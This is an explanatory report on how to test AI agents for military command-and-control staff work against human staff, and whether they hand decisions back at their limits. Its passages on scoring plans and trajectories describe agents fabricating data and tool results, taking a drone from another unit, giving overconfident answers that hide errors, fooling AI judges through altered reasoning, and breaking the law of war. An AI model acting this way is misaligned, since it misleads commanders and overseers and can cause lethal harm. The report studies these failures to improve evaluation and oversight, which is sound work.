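# Verifying that AI agents match human staff at command-and-control tasks and hand decisions back at their limits

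## Command and control, AI agents and the two things to be shown

Command and control (C2) is the exercise of authority and direction by a commander over assigned forces, together with the supporting staff work. The official US definition, given in NIST's glossary entry *Command and Control*, also includes the people, equipment, communications and procedures that a commander uses to plan and direct operations. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) distinguish command, which sets the intent and the starting conditions, from control, which changes those conditions as events unfold. They add that the definition does not specify who or what performs each function, so staff work can pass from a person to a machine and still count as C2.

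Armed forces now want AI agents to do some of that staff work. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own queries and tools. Before commanders can rely on an agent, somebody has to show two things: that it does the work at least as well as the people who do it now, and that it detects when it cannot do the work and passes the decision to a person who can make it.

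### From sensor report to order

*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026), a philosopher's critique of military AI agents, gives an example with three reports. A drone films four vehicles on a road, a ground patrol reports "a small convoy" nearby, and an intercepted message asks for fuel for a different number of trucks. The intelligence staff have to work out whether this is one convoy or two, and whether the vehicles are military at all. This job is called fusion, which means combining reports from several sensors or sources into one picture of what is where. Much of it is dull reconciliation. For example, a radar may measure a truck's speed as 45 mph and a camera tracker as 38 because the two instruments have different delays and viewing angles, and a careless analyst would plot two trucks. But sometimes the mismatch is informative, since a fuel request that doesn't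 fit the vehicles on film may mean that part of the convoy is somewhere else.

Planners then draft courses of action (COAs), which are candidate plans specifying which units do what, where and when. Here the COAs might be an air strike, a roadblock, or leaving the convoy alone and following it to its destination. According to a Center for Army Lessons Learned handbook on the US Army's planning procedure, early errors become a growing problem as planning continues. If the intelligence staff have mistakenly merged two convoys into one, every COA will be based on that error.

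Each COA also needs aircraft, troops or fuel that others want. Resource allocation means assigning limited units, aircraft or supplies to competing tasks, and problems with a promising plan often appear at this stage. For example, the aircraft closest to the convoy may be the only cover for a patrol in trouble thirty miles away. The commander picks a COA and gives the order. The staff watch what happens and propose corrections.

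American staffs already do much of this in one piece of software, Palantir's Maven Smart System. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, an image-recognition model puts a yellow box around a possible target in live video. A user selects the box, compares the available strike assets by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result. In 2024 the version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, has said that staff used to do the same work across eight or nine systems, moving detections by hand. American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army corps with about 20 people in its targeting cell matched a celebrated cell from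 the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. This saves a lot of labour, but a small, fast cell can still pick wrong targets.

### How an agent differs from an older decision aid

Older C2 software mostly did one job. The U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026) describes systems that each handled a single function, such as fires or logistics, and that the Army is now replacing with shared data and AI applications. Designers also had to decide beforehand what would matter. Davidovic explains that they could program an alert for anything that crossed a perimeter, but a commander who decided mid-operation that she cared about finding a hostage had no way to tell the software.

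An agent built on a large language model can take that instruction in plain words. The model reads the goal, plans some steps and calls a tool, such as a database search or a request to a sensor. It then reads the result, assesses whether the goal is met, and repeats the process if not. Richard and colleagues list seven properties that follow from this design. Of these, memory, delegation and the choice of sources change a staff's work the most.

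An agent might maintain the picture of the sea around a group of warships by querying whichever radar, aircraft or sonar seems most likely to fill the current gap. Its choice of what to query determines what the commander will know, even though the work looks clerical. Richard and colleagues count this choice as a transfer of decision rights from the staff to the system. A tester who gives the agent a fixed set of reports therefore leaves this part of its job untested.

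Memory also makes an agent both more useful and harder to test. Davidovic imagines an agent that has recorded an area as low-threat, receives new radar data, matches it to a pattern that came before an earlier ambush, and raises the threat level. A good analyst would do the same. But the agent may now respond differently to the same report from one week to the next, even though nobody has updated it, so test results from the earlier week may no longer hold.

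A planning agent might also delegate, giving supply to one subagent, strike options to another and reconnaissance to a third, then merging their answers into a course of action (COA). The subagents may report in ordinary prose, so the next agent may treat imprecise wording as fact. The final plan can read well even if it depends on an error in an intermediate step, so testers need the trajectory (the full sequence of an agent's steps) as well as the output.

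Richard and colleagues compared these properties with 240 test practices drawn from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO. They concluded that agents weaken all eight assumptions behind the practices, including that behaviour is repeatable and that evidence stays current. They based this on reasoning from the properties and did not test any agents. They also acknowledge that classified programmes may already have dealt with some of the gaps.

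In an older system, the designers fix the points at which the software must hand a decision back to a human, usually with a confidence threshold. In an agent, Davidovic argues, the language model decides when to do so. It may task another sensor instead, or go ahead at lower confidence because its memory contains a case where tree shade altered a vehicle's colour. Even where the designers have written an explicit rule for handing back, the model has to interpret it. Engineers can limit the model's discretion by putting hard checks outside it, which should work well enough for a time limit or a boundary on a map. It is much less clear how to write such a check for a condition like "the evidence is too thin".

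### Agent Network

These questions became pressing in 2026 because the United States began to field such a system. On 9 January the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy with seven "pace-setting projects". One of them, Agent Network, was to develop agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. The strategy called for first demonstrations by users within six months.

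The Department of War launched its Agent Network on 25 June, according to MeriTalk. The department's announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. Palantir and a smaller firm, Lumbra, supply the technology, and the US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America are partners. The department promises that commanders will "remain in charge of every decision" and that the network will not select or strike targets autonomously. It also promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding.

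The department promised testing but specified no measure, comparison group or pass mark. In April, two months before the launch, Robert Malpass, one of its AI officials, praised a test team that was working "tirelessly" on how to evaluate the safety and reliability of workflows that use AI, according to the Potomac Officers Club's *Agent Network*. This suggests that the methods were still being developed at that point.

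Other parts of the January strategy could weaken testing. It includes test and evaluation and certification in a passage on eliminating "blockers", and it creates a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The passage could be aimed at slow test procedures or at the tests themselves. But the department also writes in the strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and it calls for new models to reach soldiers within 30 days of public release, which gives a test team at most a month per model.

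Outsiders have doubts about the agents too. Illia Pashkov, who runs an AI company, said in Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* that agents can't tell when they are going wrong unless their builders have been careful. A defence intelligence official outside the programme conceded in the same article that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible. These are opinions, not measurements, but they concern what the department has promised to test.

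It has also become harder to tell who would be accountable for the results. The office in charge of Agent Network is now called the Super Intelligence Office, after a presidential order in September replaced "AI" with "SI" in federal usage. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the office's programmes continue, but that its website now lists only two officials and Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who directs Maven.

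### Performance and handback are separate claims

Richard and colleagues frame testing as an assurance case, which consists of claims about a system, the evidence for them, and the argument that links the two. For an agent on a C2 staff, two claims matter most. The performance claim is that the agent does specified tasks, under stated conditions, at least as well as the people who do them now. The US Air Force's DASH experiments, which set AI tools beside human staff, are relevant to this claim. The second claim concerns handback, which in this report means the system's passing of a decision or task to a person. The handback claim is that when the agent cannot do a task well enough, it detects this and passes the decision to a person who is able to take it.

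An agent can be better than human staff at the work and still be poor at recognising its limits. Suppose, for example, that a human staff gets 85 of 100 decisions right, while Agent A gets 92 right and reports 92 per cent confidence on every one. Agent A outperforms the staff, and its average confidence matches its accuracy. But it reports the same confidence on its eight errors as on its successes, so no rule based on confidence can separate them. Any such rule would have the agent either keep all 100 decisions or hand back all 100.

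Agent B gets only 70 right, well below the staff, but it reports high confidence on those 70 and low confidence on the other 30, so a simple confidence threshold can send the 30 to the staff. If the staff get 22 of them right, the combined score is 92, the same as that of Agent A, which is an excellent planner but gives no warning of its errors. If the staff do as well on the 30 as they do on average, the combined score is 95 or 96. This second estimate is probably too hopeful, because the decisions an agent hands back are likely to be hard for people too, and they may all arrive in the same difficult hour. B's warnings are still useful, even though it is a mediocre planner.

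There is evidence that real agents can get better at estimating how often they are right without getting better at telling which of their answers are wrong. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks. They ran each task five times and asked the agents to rate their confidence after finishing. Calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of being right, improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination, the ability to give lower confidence to wrong answers than to right ones, generally improved on the customer-service tasks but not on the general-assistant tasks, where it got worse in some of the newest models. Agent A is the extreme case of this pattern, with perfect calibration and no discrimination.

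None of these tasks was military, and Rabanser and colleagues used a single set of supporting software for each set of tasks, so the size of the effect may differ in a headquarters. A confidence score given after the task is also only one part of handback, which requires the agent to stop and pass the decision on while there is still time. Still, the experiment shows that developers can raise a model's success rate and its calibration without making its errors easier to spot.

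An agent that never made errors would not need to hand decisions back. For any other agent, the need for handback depends on which errors remain. An average error rate doesn't show this, because a miscounted truck and a mistake about a bus full of civilians each count as one error. In C2, an adversary will also try to manipulate the operational picture and look for cases that the agent gets confidently wrong.

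### Advising and acting

What handing back control means depends on whether the agent had control in the first place. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish agents whose output a person reviews before it takes effect from agents whose output is the final action. They write that an agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it acts without review.

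The department describes Agent Network as an advisory system. It has no control of forces to give up, so it hands back the judgement instead. It withholds its ranking of the COAs, identifies what it could not settle (whether the two tracks are one convoy, for instance), and passes the underlying reports to somebody with the time and knowledge to settle it. When it fails to do this, the commander sees a tidy list of options with no visible sign of a problem, and is likely to accept it because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself.

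The promise about commanders also conflicts with Davidovic's main objection here. She argues that fusion largely determines why a force hits one target and not another, so a person who approves an option at the end may contribute very little judgement. She concludes that agents of this kind cannot justifiably do fusion for lethal operations. The obvious reply is that a human still weighs the evidence and decides. Which side is right depends a good deal on whether doubtful cases reach that human marked as doubtful. Davidovic argues from how such agents work and from imagined cases, and she grants that it is unclear how far militaries have got with them. But if the handback claim fails, a commander can be formally in charge of every decision and still never see the ones that most needed their judgement.

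An acting system carries out its own decisions, such as redirecting a drone or reassigning a unit. Handing back a decision then means that the system stops, a particular person takes over, and something safe happens in between. The fallback state is what the system does safely if nobody takes over, and an acting system needs one for every function it performs. Many systems will both advise and act. Richard and colleagues sketch scenarios in which one agent proposes new tasks for units to the commander, while another adjusts priorities and resource assignments across command levels without waiting for a request. An agent that only advises on strikes may still move the sensors that inform its advice, so testers have to classify each function as advice or action instead of relying on a label for the whole system.

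For agents that act, handing back a decision is hardest when they cannot reach anyone to take it. The Decoder describes a US strategy for running agents on warships and with Marine expeditionary units, where they are supposed to keep working when an enemy has jammed or cut communications. On a ship, the crew can take a decision back. But if the officer with the authority to take it is at a headquarters the agent cannot reach, the agent can only use its fallback state.

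## Defining the tasks, the human standard and the scores

What a trial can prove depends mostly on choices testers make before it starts, and running more trials won't correct mistakes in those choices. Testers have to state their claim about the agent, decide whom to compare it with, and decide how to score a plan or a picture of the battlefield numerically.

### The claim and its operating envelope

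"The agent is as good as a human staff" sounds like a claim for an assurance case, but no set of trials could support it, because it covers every staff, every task and every enemy. Richard and colleagues think that testers can't support claims this broad about agents at present, but that narrower ones are within reach if the methods mature. A narrower claim, with invented numbers, might read:

> The agent works a 12-hour watch at a brigade headquarters with the listed radar, drone and patrol feeds, at most 60 vehicles in the area and no jamming. Under these conditions, its error in vehicle positions is at most 5 per cent higher than that of a qualified two-person crew using the crew's current tools, and it labels no more civilian vehicles as military than the crew does.

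The role and conditions at the start form the operating envelope, the range in which testers have tried the agent and commanders have some reason to trust it. The claim doesn't cover a day with 200 vehicles or a jammed radar, however well the agent did in the trial. The 5 per cent is the non-inferiority margin, which is how much worse than the crew the agent can be and still pass. A smaller margin takes more trials to demonstrate.

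The evidence for this claim would be scores from the agent and from several crews on the same simulated watches. The assurance case also needs an argument that those watches resemble real ones, which Richard and colleagues consider the weak point for agents. If the testers recorded the feeds for these watches in exercises where the opposing force never used decoys, they could score the agent accurately and still learn little about how it would cope with an enemy that uses them.

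The idea of an envelope comes partly from automated driving, where manufacturers declare the road types, weather and speeds that a car can handle, and testers sample scenarios from those conditions. Richard and colleagues argue that this is difficult to copy for military operations because the conditions are much harder to list in advance and an enemy has a strong incentive to create ones that aren't on the list.

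An envelope should also specify what the agent may decide. In one scenario, an agent proposes moving a maintenance unit between support areas and, an hour before the main attack, reassigning the unit that screens it. A tester who sorts cases by type of order would put both under "reassign a unit" and might test only one.

Commanders need to know how an AI agent performs at the limits of its operating conditions, but testers can be tempted to stop at the middle of the range. In a RAND study for the US Air Force, *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control*, Walsh, Menthe and colleagues (2021) examined 241 metrics from 30 programmes of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Of the metrics that measured an algorithm's own performance, 62 per cent concerned whether its answers were valid or how close they came to the best answer. Only 10 per cent concerned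 robustness, which is whether performance holds up as conditions change, although the study's expert panel had ranked robustness first among eight qualities that command-and-control software needs. Walsh and colleagues attribute the gap partly to researchers' habit of showing that a system works in limited conditions before varying them, which is a reasonable order of work.

### Choosing the comparator

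A human baseline is the measured performance of specified people on the same tasks as the AI agent, under stated conditions. Researchers often neglect to specify the people. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues argue in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) that any claim of "human-level" AI depends on which tasks are in the benchmark and which people happened to take it. They cite a review of such baselines that found small convenience samples, different test versions for people and models, and no estimates of uncertainty.

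Researchers choose very different people to set the human standard. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, which suits a test of general intelligence but not a test of the work done by a brigade's night watch. The military equivalent is a sample of typical operators, whom testers should pick from the duty roster rather than from volunteers. If the agent matches these operators, testers can conclude that it would do about as well as an ordinary shift, but not that it would match the people a commander would put on shift for a major operation.

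*TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems with researchers at designing experiments, instead uses the best expert attempt at each task as its standard. It recruited 24 specialists, paid each to study the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and had at least two attempt every task. Beating this standard is impressive, but an agent that falls short of it could still be much better than the people now doing the job.

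Using the best attempt on each task also overstates what one expert can do, because the best attempts come from different people. If two experts each succeed on 70 per cent of tasks, and their failures are independent, at least one of them succeeds on 91 per cent. A headquarters can't hire one person who combines both experts' successes, but it could perhaps get some of the benefit by having two people do the work separately.

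For a decision about fielding an agent, the most relevant comparison is usually with the whole staff using its present tools, since the agent would replace or join them. This comparison also takes the most staff time. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tests AI models on military planning using a kind of brief that takes a planning team a week or more to write, so it used its experts' time to write the grading criteria and collected no human briefs.

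The tools staff use now may include AI. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) had two people attempt each of its software-building tasks with an AI coding assistant and a soft limit of four hours. The agent scored below the stronger of the two on most tasks, and on three tasks it scored no better than either. Neither side was consistently ahead, so the result depends a good deal on whether the agent is compared with the better attempt or the average one. A staff that already uses Maven is harder to beat than one without it, and beating a staff without Maven would prove little about American headquarters today.

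Testers can also handicap the humans by accident. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists medical diagnosis among the fields where AI has passed the expert baseline, but according to its notes, the physicians were generalists working without search. *MMTB* (2026), a benchmark of agents that edit media files by typed command, reports no human baseline because human editors normally use graphical programs. Making them type commands would handicap them, while letting them use their own programs would compare interfaces as well as workers. In a headquarters, the second comparison is the useful one, because the commander is choosing between staff with their usual tools and agents with theirs.

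A tester could favour either the agents or the people by choosing the time limit. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared the two at data analysis, writing, design and similar work, and found that the agents finished 88 per cent faster but did worse work. *ALE-Bench* (2025), which uses programming contests, found that AI generally did better against humans in short contests than in long ones. The best time limit is the real task's deadline. Where real deadlines vary, the tester should report results at several of them.

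*ALE-Bench* also shows why an average isn't enough. One model was rated similarly to a band of human contestants, but the spread of its results was noticeably different. An agent that is brilliant on most nights and disastrous on one can have the same average as a staff that is mediocre every night, and most commanders would prefer one to the other.

Giving agents and human staff equal information is harder than it was with older software, because a fixed folder of reports doesn't test the agent's choice of what to query. Giving both the same access to sensors and databases does test that choice, but Richard and colleagues note that when the tester changes the scenario, the agent may also consult different sources, which makes it hard to tell which change altered the result. Running some trials with a fixed folder and others with access to the sensors and databases would be a sensible compromise.

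Testers should publish their choices. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI on chemical and biological risks, calls for testers to report the number of people in the baseline, their qualifications, how they were recruited, how long they had, and any important differences between the human and AI tests. If there is no human baseline, it calls for testers to explain why. Nothing in that list is specific to chemistry, so armed forces could adopt it almost unchanged.

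### Objections to a human standard

One objection to using a human baseline is that people may not be good enough. Suppose tired crews mistake one civilian bus in fifty for a troop carrier. An agent that does the same has matched the baseline, and it may repeat the error in every headquarters that runs it. The example claim above has this weakness, since it limits the agent's misidentifications only relative to the crew's.

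The natural remedy is to require the agent to meet an absolute limit on the gravest errors as well as pass the comparison with human crews. But the limit can mislead if commanders consider it alone. Suppose the limit is one such error in 200, the agent makes one in 100, and the present crews make one in 50. Rejecting the agent would leave the worse performer in place. Commanders therefore need to know both whether the agent's error rate is acceptable and how it compares with the present crews' rate. Sometimes the right response will include changing how people do the task.

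Another objection, that nobody can score command judgement, seems correct for some decisions but doesn't apply to most staff work. A commander who accepts heavier losses to save a bridge has weighed things that have no common unit, and another good commander might choose differently. Several experts consulted by Walsh and colleagues made a similar point about software, writing that it is meaningless to call a solution optimal if goals are unclear. For such decisions, testers should not claim that the agent matches a commander. But most staff work involves questions that have definite answers, such as whether there are four trucks on the road or whether the aircraft in a plan have enough fuel. The difficult cases to score are in between, where experts can judge a plan but can't mark it against an answer key.

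Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* that testing AI alone against people alone steers developers towards replacing workers, and that researchers should measure how well people and AI do together. Part of their case is economic and has little bearing on a headquarters, but they also cite a more relevant earlier finding. Making an AI system more accurate on its own can make the team perform worse, because people struggle to predict when a more complex model will fail.

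Kulveit and colleagues recommend standalone tests as cheap screening, followed by trials with simulated users and then, for systems close to deployment, with real ones. This is surely right for an advisory agent, because the performance claim is about the agent, and evidence for it can't show what happens when a tired officer reads the agent's advice. Standalone results matter more for an agent that acts without review.

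### Scoring the fused picture

In an exercise or a simulation, testers know where every vehicle was, so they can measure how far a fused picture is from the truth. The picture can be wrong in several ways at once, because a track can be in the wrong place, a real vehicle can have no track, and a track can have no real vehicle. *Generalized optimal sub-pattern assignment metric* (Rahmathullah, García-Fernández and Svensson, 2016) combines these errors in a single score, GOSPA, in which lower is better.

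To compute it, the tester pairs tracks with real objects in whichever way gives the lowest total. Each pair costs the distance between track and object, and each missed object or false track costs a fixed penalty. *Non-Myopic Sensor Control for Target Search and Track* (2023) sets out the formula term by term:

GOSPA = [ Σ d(x, y)^p + (c^p / 2) × (missed + false) ]^(1/p)

Here d(x, y) is the distance between an object x and its track y, and the sum runs over all the pairs. The cutoff c is the largest distance at which a track can count as belonging to an object. The exponent p is at least 1, and a higher p gives large errors more weight.

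In an example with p = 1, there are four trucks on a road. The agent locates three with errors of 20, 30 and 50 metres, misses the fourth, and plots a truck that doesn't exist. The human crew finds all four but places each one 60 metres off. With a cutoff of 200 metres, the agent scores 100 + 100 × 2 = 300 and the crew scores 240, so the crew wins. With a cutoff of 100 metres, the agent wins because its score falls to 100 + 50 × 2 = 200 while the crew's stays at 240.

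The two pictures have not changed. The cutoff sets how much a missed truck matters compared with a misplaced one, which is a military judgement, not a technical setting. Testers should get the cutoff from the people who will use the picture and fix it before seeing any results. They should also publish location errors, misses and false tracks separately, because different errors matter to a staff preparing an ambush and a staff protecting a refugee route.

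An older score, OSPA, does something similar but divides the total by the number of objects in the larger of the two sets. One missed truck therefore counts for less in a crowded picture than in a sparse one, which is rarely what a commander wants. *Spooky effect in optimal OSPA estimation and how GOSPA solves it* (2019) also describes how, under OSPA, a change in the evidence about one object can alter the best-scoring estimate of unrelated objects far away.

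Both scores in their basic form cover one moment at a time, so they don't detect swapped tracks. If a troop carrier and a bus enter a tunnel together and the agent confuses them when they come out, the basic score is still perfect because every position is right, but the label "hostile" has moved to the bus. *GOSPA and T-GOSPA quasi-metrics for evaluation of multi-object tracking algorithms* (2025) gives such swaps as a reason to score whole trajectories. The trajectory version of GOSPA adds a penalty for each switch, and *Occlusion-Aware Multi-Object Tracking via Expected Probability of Detection* (2025) uses it to split the total into location errors, misses, false objects and switches. *Probabilistic Trajectory GOSPA* (2025) extends this version to trackers that report how certain they are of each track.

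A distance-based score doesn't measure whether the agent identifies objects correctly, so testers can also use a table with each vehicle's true type down the side and the agent's label along the top. The off-diagonal cells are the identification errors. Listing them separately shows mistakes that an average would hide, such as a bus labelled as a troop carrier.

### Scoring an allocation

Allocation problems are sometimes simple enough to have a provably best answer. Suppose that a commander has three identical search aircraft and two areas to search. Area A is worth 10 and each aircraft sent there has a 0.5 chance of detecting the target. Area B is worth 6, with a chance of 0.6. The score of an allocation is the sum, over the areas, of

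V × (1 − the product of the miss probabilities)

where V is the value of the area. The product is the chance that every aircraft sent there misses. Two aircraft in A both miss with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so A contributes 10 × 0.75 = 7.5. One aircraft in B contributes 6 × 0.6 = 3.6.

| Aircraft to A | Aircraft to B | Score | Share of the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 8.75 | 79% |
| 2 | 1 | 11.1 | 100% |
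| 1 | 2 | 10.04 | 90% |
| 0 | 3 | 5.62 | 51% |

An agent that sends one aircraft to A and two to B reaches 90 per cent of the optimum. The agent is ahead if staff typically reach 85 per cent on such problems, but well behind if they typically reach 98. Scoring by share of the optimum puts easy and hard problems on one scale, but judging the agent still requires a human baseline.

The optimum is also only as reliable as its inputs. In this example the values hardly matter, since sending two aircraft to A remains best until B is worth more than about 10.4. The assumption that aircraft miss independently matters more. If the same cloud blinds every aircraft over an area, a second aircraft there adds nothing, and both mixed allocations score 8.6.

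Real problems quickly become hard to solve. Walsh and colleagues tested two methods on a day of air missions with 20 aircraft, four tankers, eight bases and 50 candidate missions. A simple rule that schedules missions in order of importance came within 17 per cent of the optimum in two seconds. A mathematical solver took ten minutes to find a better schedule, and was within 2 per cent of the optimum after ten hours. With the solver, each tanker flight refuelled an average of 7.5 missions, compared with 2.6 under the rule.

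Which method is better depends on how soon the situation will change, so testers should report the score together with the time it took. The study compared two pieces of software with each other and with a mathematical ideal. According to the study, two shifts of human planners normally spend 24 hours on a plan like this, but it didn't test planners on the same problem, so it doesn't show how either piece of software would compare with them.

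### Scoring plans without an answer key

Testers call an independent standard that separates right from wrong behaviour an "oracle". The truck positions in an exercise are an oracle, and so is the solver's best allocation, but a course of action has none. Richard and colleagues point out that two staffs may give the same planning agent the same problem and get different plans without either staff making a mistake. Both plans may be sound, so a tester who marks them by their similarity to a model answer will penalise good ideas for being different.

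Some aspects of a plan are either right or wrong, and software can check them. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) warn in *IFPV* that language models can write plans that read well but contain conflicting actions, break resource limits or require impossible manoeuvres. Their system checks each plan against hard constraints before running it. A plan that fails these checks is bad however well it reads, so the share of infeasible plans is one of the few uncontroversial planning scores.

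Simulation goes further by playing the plan out against an opponent. Huang and colleagues criticise many simulated opponents for following fixed scripts, which means a plan is never tested against an enemy that adapts. They built an opponent that predicts where the important units are heading and moves its defences accordingly, and it suppressed the attacking side's plans 32 per cent more than a rule-based one did. The same plan can therefore look strong or weak depending on the opponent, and a harsher opponent isn't necessarily more realistic. If agent and staff plans both go through the simulator, they should face the same opponents, including some that neither the agent nor the staff have practised against.

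To judge what software can't, testers need expert raters who don't know which plan came from the agent. *ShellBench* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark, GDPval, that used blind expert preferences to compare the work of AI models and professionals in 44 occupations. A preference shows which of two plans an expert would rather have, but not whether either is fit to use. Blinding a military comparison also takes some effort because machine-written plans tend to have a recognisable style. Testers can at least put all the plans into the same order format and limit their length.

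Experts disagree with each other, which limits what their ratings can prove. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) found that human raters agreed most on copying an image, a task with an external target, and less on two tasks that were open-ended, as planning is.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, mostly at the data company Scale AI, have made the most detailed attempt so far to score military planning without an answer key. They wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve staff documents that are incomplete and partly contradictory. For each crisis, the AI model has to write a mission analysis, which defines the problem before the staff drafts courses of action. Experts wrote 1,257 yes-or-no criteria for scoring these analyses. One criterion, for a crisis off Cuba, is whether the analysis points out the tension between protecting civilians now and preparing for a regime change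 that nobody has yet authorised. An analysis gains nine points for covering something essential and two for a useful nuance, and loses five or nine for a harmful mistake.

The best of the twenty models satisfied 62 per cent of the criteria. Across the main set of sixteen, models satisfied 58 per cent of the criteria whose answer was in a single document, but only 33 per cent of those that required a planner's inference. About six failures in ten were omissions. An omission leaves no wrong sentence to catch, so a rater who looks only for errors will miss most failures. Models that make fewer mistakes also don't reliably omit less. GPT-6 Astra made the fewest harmful mistakes but ranked only fifth on coverage, a difference that a single score would hide.

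Even with criteria this specific, the experts often differed. Four trained planners graded the same 190 items, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They split two against two on 26 items. With this much disagreement, a gap of a few points between an agent's score and a human staff's isn't enough to say with much confidence that one performed better.

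A content filter cut off nine of Claude Fable 5.1's briefs in mid-sentence, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues graded the fragments as they stood. This is fair for the performance claim, because the staff would have had no usable brief. Testers shouldn't record such a cut-off as a handback, though, since the model passed nothing on to anyone.

### What a good final plan can hide

If an agent recommends a roadblock on the northern road and the convoy takes that road, a tester who reads only the recommendation will give full marks. But the trajectory might show that the agent called a database that doesn't exist, made up a fuel report to fill the gap, and guessed right by luck. Next time it may guess wrong and be just as confident.

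*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* found that agents often masked poor work by fabricating data. While preparing a plan, an agent can also do damage that the final plan doesn't show, for instance by taking a drone away from another unit to answer a minor question.

One remedy is to check the log automatically against rules about the order of events. A rule might require the agent to query the register of protected sites before it proposes any strike. Such a rule works however the agent words its plan, but it catches only the faults that somebody thought of. Expert review of each step catches more, though Richard and colleagues list its cost and scale as the main drawback. Testers who check the agent's steps should also log those of the human staff, because people take shortcuts and make lucky guesses too, and it would be unfair to judge only the agent on how it reached its result.

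A good tactical score can also hide breaches of the law. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 anonymised situations from wars since 1945, and scored legal compliance separately from tactical quality (choice of target, allocation, timing and preserving one's own force). Some small models broke the law in nearly 70 per cent of cases. The benchmark also counts how often a model mentions the legal constraints that apply. A model that obeys a rule without mentioning it may have done so by luck.

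### AI models as judges

Expert planners are scarce, so testers increasingly use another AI model to grade plans. Results so far suggest that these AI judges are useful for comparing systems but less reliable for grading a single plan.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which concerns the planning of scientific experiments, compared AI judges with two experts on one of the skills it grades. When scores were averaged for each model, the AI judges' ranking of the models correlated at 0.86 and 0.92 with the experts' rankings. On individual pieces of reasoning, the correlations fell to 0.59 and 0.72. The correlation between the two experts also fell, from 0.94 to 0.65, so much of the problem lies in the task. Averaging reduces the noise, which helps a developer choose between two versions of an agent but doesn't help an officer judge whether a particular plan is sound.

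Comparing an AI judge with the average of several experts can overstate how well it matches a human expert. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), the AI judge agreed with the average of 16 experts better than the experts agreed with one another. But averaging cancels out individual quirks, so a competent human would probably also agree with the average better than with a single colleague. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues made a fairer comparison by removing one planner at a time and testing whether the AI judge or the removed planner better matched the majority of the other three. The AI judge scored a kappa of 0.46, close to the removed planner's 0.52, but agreement fell to 0.21 on the most harmful mistakes, apparently because the wording of those items confused both people and AI.

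*Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) reports a weighted kappa of 0.60 between an AI judge and one human expert. The expert could see the judge's scores while rating, which the paper acknowledges probably inflated the agreement. The expert still gave higher scores than the judge, by 0.4 points on outputs that the judge rated highly and by 1.4 points on those it rated lowest. Because this difference grows as quality falls, the judge's scores will exaggerate the gap between agent and staff, whereas a constant difference would cancel out of the comparison.

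AI judges can do well on narrow questions about single steps. In *ClawTrack* (2026), an AI judge and three professionals scored 50 steps from agents' trajectories. Kappa was 0.85 between the judge and the professionals, compared with 0.87 among the professionals. Agreement was a little lower on whether the agent had checked its results properly, which is more a matter of opinion.

Comparing whole trajectories brings other risks. *BabelJudge* (2026) warns that a judge may prefer the longer trajectory, overlook a call to a nonexistent tool, or miss that the agent gave a tool the wrong values. It tests a judge by damaging a correct trajectory on purpose and checking whether the judge still prefers the original. A military tester could do the same by planting wrong grid references in good trajectories and counting how often the judge catches them.

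An adversary might also exploit these weaknesses. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised an AI judge's false positives by up to 90 per cent. They conclude that AI judges are better suited to exploration and triage than to certification, and the evidence above supports that conclusion.

An AI judge could also bias comparisons with human staff by preferring machine prose to that of staff officers. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues couldn't check for this because they had no briefs written by people. They did check whether judges from three companies favoured models from their own family, and found an effect of at most 0.03 on a scale where a perfect brief scores 1. Before relying on a judge for these comparisons, testers would need experts to grade a sample of human and machine briefs blind, and then check whether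 the judge's scores differ from the experts' by the same amount for both kinds.

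## What comparisons of AI with military staff have found

The best-known comparisons of AI with military staff are three experiments the US Air Force ran in Las Vegas in 2025, called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In each experiment, several software companies and an Air Force team had about two weeks to build tools for one narrow part of battle management, the work of directing aircraft and other forces during a fight. Military crews then did the task with and without AI.

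The results reached the public through press releases and officers' remarks to reporters. The Air Force doesn't seem to have published a technical report with the number of participants, the number of plans or the scoring rules, so readers can't tell what the reported percentages are based on. The Air Force also has an interest in the results because it wants the tools it is reporting on.

### DASH 1: choosing an action

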